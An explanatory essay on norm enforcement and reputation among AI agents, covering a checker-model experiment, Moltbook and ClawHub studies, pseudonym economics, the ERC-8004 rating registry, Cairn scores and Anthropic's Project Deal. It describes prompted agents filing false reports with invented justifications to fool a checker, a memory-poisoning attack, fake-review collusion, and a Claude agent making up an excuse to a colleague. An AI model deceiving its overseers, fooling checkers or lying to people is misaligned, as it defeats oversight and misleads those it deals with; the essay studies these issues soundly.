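The checker was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, because a larger one would cost too much on a big platform. Escalation used less of the checker's time than checking every report in 8 of the 12 settings, but about the same amount on average. Across settings, it used from 63% to 171% as much time. One likely reason for the variation is that banned agents stop filing reports, so a rule that keeps more agents in the market can result in more reports to process.

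A checker that uses little compute also makes mistakes. When the prompt told violators in the fishery to abuse reports, checking reports before acting on them scored 0.92, no better than acting on every report. That prompt also told violators to invent convincing justifications, which the checker read as part of each report. Ye and Steinhardt warn that a sophisticated attacker could target the checker directly, but they did not test this.

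### Would these rules deter a selfish agent?

Suppose one of the 16 marketers, each with 4 votes, files a false report that has probability e of fooling the checker. If the platform only checks reports before acting on them, a marketer caught lying keeps its 4 votes, so lying raises its expected votes whenever e is above zero. If the platform also removes marketers caught lying, a liar expects 4.27·e votes per round instead of 4, so lying raises its expected votes only if e is above about 94%.

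But the same calculation applies to honest reports, so a selfish agent that sees a real violation should stay silent unless it is at least 94% sure the checker will agree. Removing false reporters could therefore make second-order free riding worse. Under escalation, a mistaken reporter loses only influence over later checks. This makes honest reporting safer, but it also means that an agent with no other use for its influence has little to lose by lying.

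The experiment could not measure such deterrence. Agents knew from the prompt that a report's target might be banned, but they were not told that false reporters could be penalized, and they never learned whether the checker had accepted their reports. The stricter rules worked by filtering out bad reports and removing bad agents, not by making agents more honest. If agents knew the rules, they might file fewer false reports, fewer honest ones, or both.

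Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that dividing agents into good and bad is a simplification. Many self-interested agents would report honestly until a lie became valuable enough. The researchers' mathematical analysis of the reliability scores covers only a single agent that lies at a steady rate, but groups of abusers would probably time and coordinate their lies.

### A hybrid of norm and mechanism

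The written norms did not stop the violators, and when enforcement was left entirely to the agents, violators could end a rival's participation with a false report. People in some cities also punished cooperators in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, but those punishments only took money. Peer enforcement worked better once a central checker judged which accusations were true and a designed formula determined whose accusations to examine.

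The resulting system combines informal reporting with formal enforcement. The agents still watched each other, so the platform did not have to inspect everyone, and the compliant agents reported violations without being paid. Their willingness to report came from their training or their prompt, so it is an assumption of the experiment rather than an effect of the rules. The platform judged the reports and imposed the penalties. Valencia's irrigation system works similarly, with farmers and guards making accusations and a court deciding them.

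### Enforcement on live platforms

Researchers can observe enforcement outside a simulation on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. In an early study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analyzed about 39,000 posts and found that those containing instructions drew more replies warning of danger. But they identified warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", which can also appear in replies that don't object to anything.

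*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 148,000 agents, also reported that agents enforced norms. Its main evidence is 305 posts complaining about automated posts for creating and trading tokens, all made in communities that had nothing to do with tokens. The automated posts made up 96% of all posts on February 9. Moltbook had nearly 600,000 token posts that month, so there was about one complaint for every 2,000 of them. Agents evidently recognized the spam as a violation, but there is no sign that complaining reduced it.

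Agents rarely used downvotes, the site's built-in sanction. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit, a similar site for people, they typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

Criticism also seldom reached its target. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit but only 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The few agents that returned often corrected themselves or clarified their meaning. In a controlled test, agents had to see the criticism itself, not just a notification. Zhang and colleagues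 therefore blame the platform's design more than the models' abilities.

Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist from the site and carry it out, so changes to the site's instructions serve as natural experiments. New agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 after Moltbook limited what they could do in their first 24 hours. General advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work, unlike soft guidance.

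Their data on written prohibitions are less clear. On February 14, Moltbook updated its instructions to ban cryptocurrency promotion in its main community. The number of such posts fell by 83%, but other posts fell too, so the share promoting cryptocurrency dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7% in the first week. The share fell to about 15% later that month, then jumped to 53% after the site loosened its rules on following other agents and added a test for new posts. A written ban alone was not a dependable restraint, as in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment.

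None of this tests whether Moltbook's agents would abuse a power to remove rivals. The agents earned nothing by taking part, so they had little to gain from false reports. Their owners also partly determined how they behaved. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people write the files that set each agent's personality and posting rules, and how human operators ran spam campaigns on the site.

False reports could be more valuable on ClawHub, a registry where people publish add-on skills for AI agents and popular skills rank higher. Under an earlier policy, ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported, and each user could have 20 active reports. Four accounts working together could therefore have hidden 20 competing skills until a moderator restored them. Moderators could also ban users who abused reports, and ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* still warns that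 such abuse can lead to action against an account.

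## Whether an AI agent can have a reputation

Reputation deters cheating only if whoever decided to cheat bears the loss later, and an AI agent can change its name, and much else, more easily than a person can. For example, banning an account for false reports, as ClawHub may do, or giving it a bad rating deters its owner only if a new account is hard to get.

### The price of a new name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled what happens when players can change their names freely. In each round, players meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section. A fixed share of them, α, then leaves, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Anyone can look up everything done under a name, but a player can drop its name at any time and return as a newcomer.

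If players could not change names, they could cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against those who had cheated in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and others will cooperate with it again. Threatening that the whole group will defect forever after any defection also fails in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and would trigger the threat.

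Cooperation can survive if established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 on average in its first round, while an established player earns 1.06. A player that cheats gains 1, but it has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, when it would earn 1.11 less as a newcomer. Its expected loss is therefore also 1, so it gains nothing by cheating.

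The average payoff falls to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 here instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where mistakes are rare. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can easily take new names, and it lowers the payoffs of honest newcomers. The loss grows with turnover. If a fifth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is 0.89, and if more than about 38% leave, even defecting against every newcomer does not deter cheating. This could be a problem for AI agents, which an owner may start for one task and then delete.

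To allow for new names in the opening section's condition, let R be the total cost of starting again under a new name, including any fee and the profit the agent misses while others distrust it. An agent that others catch will start again if this costs less than keeping its old name, so cheating does not pay when

g ≤ p·min(R, δv/(1−δ))

With δ = 0.9, v = 5 and p = 0.5 as before, future good standing is worth 45 and the limit for an agent that can't change its name is 22.5. If a new name is free and others trust it at once, R is 0 and so is the limit, however valuable the old name was. If others refuse to deal with a new name for two rounds, R is 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55 and the limit is about 4.3. To deter an agent that could gain 10, they would have to refuse to deal with every newcomer for six rounds. An honest newcomer would then lose about 47% of the value of good standing from the start.

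An entry fee can replace these dues and allows others to trust newcomers immediately, but one fee rarely suits everyone. Suppose α is 0.1 and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee must be at least 111 to deter a rich player from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from its whole stay, so it will not join.

### What can change behind a name

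Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that language-model agents cannot support a reputation system, because something different can start acting under the same name. They say such a system needs names that last and are hard to replace, repeated dealings, and conduct that others can observe and use to predict later conduct. It also needs memory, a party that cares about losing its standing, and others who learn from what happens to that party. People meet most of these conditions without anyone arranging it, because they have bodies.

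An agent, by contrast, consists of a model, a prompt, tools and an external memory, and its owner can replace any of these without changing the name. An owner can earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. An owner with a bad record can delete the agent and start an identical one under a new name. Someone else can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

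An agent may also change without its owner's involvement, when a developer updates the model or an attacker tampers with its memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. Agents can also commit exit fraud quickly, by completing many small honest deals in a few hours and then cheating in one large one.

Hu and colleagues argue that punishment cannot reform an agent, because its weights stay fixed during use and its owner can wipe its memory. They compare the agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, and note that courts have never settled who is responsible when one body has several discontinuous selves.

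When the model or configuration behind an agent's name changes, the agent's record becomes a worse guide to what it will do. It is less clear whether such changes prevent deterrence, because an agent can avoid a penalty without having suffered or learned from one. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, o4-mini responded to the value of a good reputation although its weights did not change during the game. However, the experimenters kept each agent's name and model fixed, so they did not test whether deterrence survives such changes. Hu and colleagues similarly object that RepuNet, Ren and colleagues' reputation system, succeeded because its agents had persistent identities and stable configurations.

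Deterrence therefore works only if whoever controls the agent's conduct loses something when the agent cheats. This is usually the owner, who chooses the model and writes the prompt.

### Owners, developers and deposits

If the record belongs to the owner, replacing the model or starting a fresh copy doesn't erase it. The owner also has more to lose. Suppose an owner has 20 agents that each earn 5 per round from good standing. If all the owner's customers left after one agent cheated, the owner would lose 900 instead of 45. This larger loss is less of a deterrent to an owner who has all 20 agents cheat at once, because the gain from cheating also grows with the number of agents.

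Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions can reach the operators of today's commercial services. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, until the human who takes the blame has had little control over what happened. Some agents may have no owner. But a platform can refuse to admit agents without an identifiable owner, though this also excludes some honest ones. Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal for "algorithmic corporations", companies run by AI systems and owned by humans, which could hold property and answer for their conduct in court.

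A record can be linked to an owner without revealing who the owner is. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person a single identifier for each market, using encryption that prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Players would cooperate with holders of these identifiers and distrust everyone else. For AI agents, the intermediary would also have to stop an owner from collecting several identifiers through employees or shell companies.

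A developer's reputation is less useful for telling agents apart. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents relied on three families of models, so honest and dishonest owners often use models from the same developer. A developer with a reputation to protect may still have a reason to train its models to refuse to commit fraud.

A deposit can deter cheating even by an agent with no history. Suppose an agent gains g by cheating, others catch it with probability p, and it then forfeits a deposit D but can take a new name for free. It can't expect to profit from cheating if g ≤ p·D. An agent that could gain 10 therefore needs a deposit of at least 20 if others catch half of all cheats, or 100 if they catch one in ten. Swapping the model doesn't help the owner avoid this penalty, because the deposit is still at risk.

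But someone has to judge when an agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees because a fee requires no judge. The judge's mistakes can also be expensive. Suppose the judge catches half of all cheats but condemns an honest agent in one round out of ten. The deposit then has to be 25, and an honest agent that replaces it each time loses 2.5 per round on average, half of what its good standing is worth.

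Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make it too expensive to create many false identities, but they call this economic regulation, not reputation. They would prefer to monitor agents in real time and bind each name cryptographically to the model, prompt, tools and memory behind it, so that changing any of these would reset the agent's reputation. This would make records more accurate, but every routine update would make the agent a newcomer again, and Friedman and Resnick's result shows that distrust of newcomers is inefficient. An owner's record or deposit could carry over between versions and reduce the need for distrust.

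### A registry that anyone can write to

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposed a public registry that would let agents from different organizations find and assess one another. The registry went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. One part gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback from clients, and a third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

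An identity in this registry is a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback stays with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good record without having earned it. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which players who can sell their names when they leave have a reason to behave well until the end.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They did not study the third part of the registry because it was not yet in operation there.

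| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
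| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can evade this with a new wallet. The registry also sets no common scale. Some reviewers gave scores out of 5, others gave scores out of 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. If a client takes a plain average, a single extreme entry can ruin any agent's score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

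Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would not solve the problem. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about 3 cents on Base. The median agent in the data needed only one more top rating to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

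The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source, directly or through other wallets. A company might fund wallets for many independent customers, so a common source does not prove that one person controlled them. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study does not show that anyone lost money as a result.

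The registry's designers anticipated some of this. In a later draft of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, they required an agent to authorize a client before the client could leave feedback, and warned that fake identities could still inflate ratings. The deployed version dropped the authorization requirement. Keeping it would have made unsolicited attacks harder, but it would also have let an agent block feedback from clients it expected to complain.

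Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use medians, limit each reviewer's influence and require evidence of a real transaction. Such evidence would help less than it seems, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back. They also suggest that reviewers put up a stake, which they would lose if a dispute went against them. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected that a single built-in bond would not suit the wide range of uses for AI agents.

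Clients can also limit how much they risk on the basis of a rating. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a system that does this without having to identify who is cheating. Creating more fake identities does not increase the total payment that honest agents are willing to risk on them.

### Ratings that fade within days

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a platform where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Each rating is between 0 and 1, and the rater can give it less weight if the evidence is weak. A rating of 0.8 at full weight adds 0.8 to the good evidence, G, and 0.2 to the bad evidence, B. Both totals halve every three days. Cairn then calculates an average μ and a confidence level c:

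μ = (1 + G)/(2 + G + B)

c = (G + B)/(G + B + 3)

The published score is c·μ + (1 − c)/2, so it stays near 0.5 until there is enough evidence. A single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46. If 27 raters give an agent full marks on the same day, its score is 0.92, but it falls to 0.53 after 15 days without new ratings.

Forgetting old ratings keeps scores current when a service improves or gets worse, but it also lets a cheat's score recover. An agent with 27 ratings of 0 has a score of 0.08, which rises to 0.47 after 15 days if nobody rates it again. Being caught may therefore lose it little more than two weeks of business, even if it can't change its name. Cairn leaves agents whose scores have low confidence out of its recommendations, but two full-weight ratings are enough for a newcomer to qualify.

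Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in simulations, with 5 in place of 3 in the confidence formula. Agents that sometimes failed but rated others truthfully ended up with scores close to their true success rates. Agents that behaved well at first and then began to fail were caught in 95% of cases within the simulated period. Other agents then avoided them until the bad evidence faded, then tried them again and gave them more bad ratings.

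Lying raters did little damage while they were a minority. Once agents that gave everyone else a 0 approached half the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Groups that praised their own members and gave everyone else a 0 escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, so its safety depends on how easily one person can obtain many keys. Unlike Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores, Cairn's formula doesn't account for a rater's past accuracy.

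Avoiding badly rated agents also made bad agents harder to identify. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified those that always gave wrong answers almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. F1 is high only if the system catches most offenders and accuses few others. When agents refused to use anyone with a low rating or little evidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody was producing the ratings needed to expose the bad ones. A community therefore has to keep using some agents it doesn't trust, or pay someone to test them.

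Evidence from real use is still limited. Cairn's live database held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. In a separate test, a language model rated three comments by each of about 5,000 agents on Moltbook. Its average ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes, and a second model largely agreed with the first model's ratings. This suggests that votes on Moltbook measure popularity more than quality. But the raters had no stake in the result, so the test does not show that competing agents would rate one another honestly.

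### Agents trading for real people

Trading agents can also draw on the reputations of the people they represent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in its San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had a $100 budget and a short interview with Claude about what to trade and how to negotiate. The agents posted offers and haggled in Slack, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

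Anthropic describes no ratings, deposits or penalties for false descriptions. Agents sometimes made things up. One agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog blamed a slow reply on moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person online. Other agents were candid when it could cost them money. One selling a ten-year-old folding bike volunteered that the bike needed repairs, and the buyer's agent used this to bargain the price down from $75 to $65.

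The employees had their own reasons to want honest deals. They would see the goods at the handover and meet the other party again at work, and one told Claude that it was important to be seen as nice by coworkers. But Anthropic did not compare this market with one among strangers, so the experiment cannot show how much these ties mattered.

The experiment also illustrates how much the agent behind a name can change. Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents made about two more deals each. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, and the median price was $12. Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11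 preferred what Haiku had got them. If people can't tell that they have a worse agent, others can't learn it from their ratings.

These results compare models with each other, not with the best possible allocation of the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, so at least some trades could have been better. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about their tastes, and their agents then traded the books. The employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing.

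Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. A norm of honesty between agents would do little to fill that gap. Anthropic also re-ran the trading dozens of times and found that an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did. In Project Deal, too, telling agents to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices.

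Both markets were unusually safe. The participants worked for one company, and Claude models represented all of them. Anthropic notes that it did not make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial, and that the volunteers were self-selected. An agent that lied about a $12 item could gain only a few dollars, and its owner might have to explain the lie to a colleague. On a registry like ERC-8004, an owner could cheat a stranger for much more and return under a new name.
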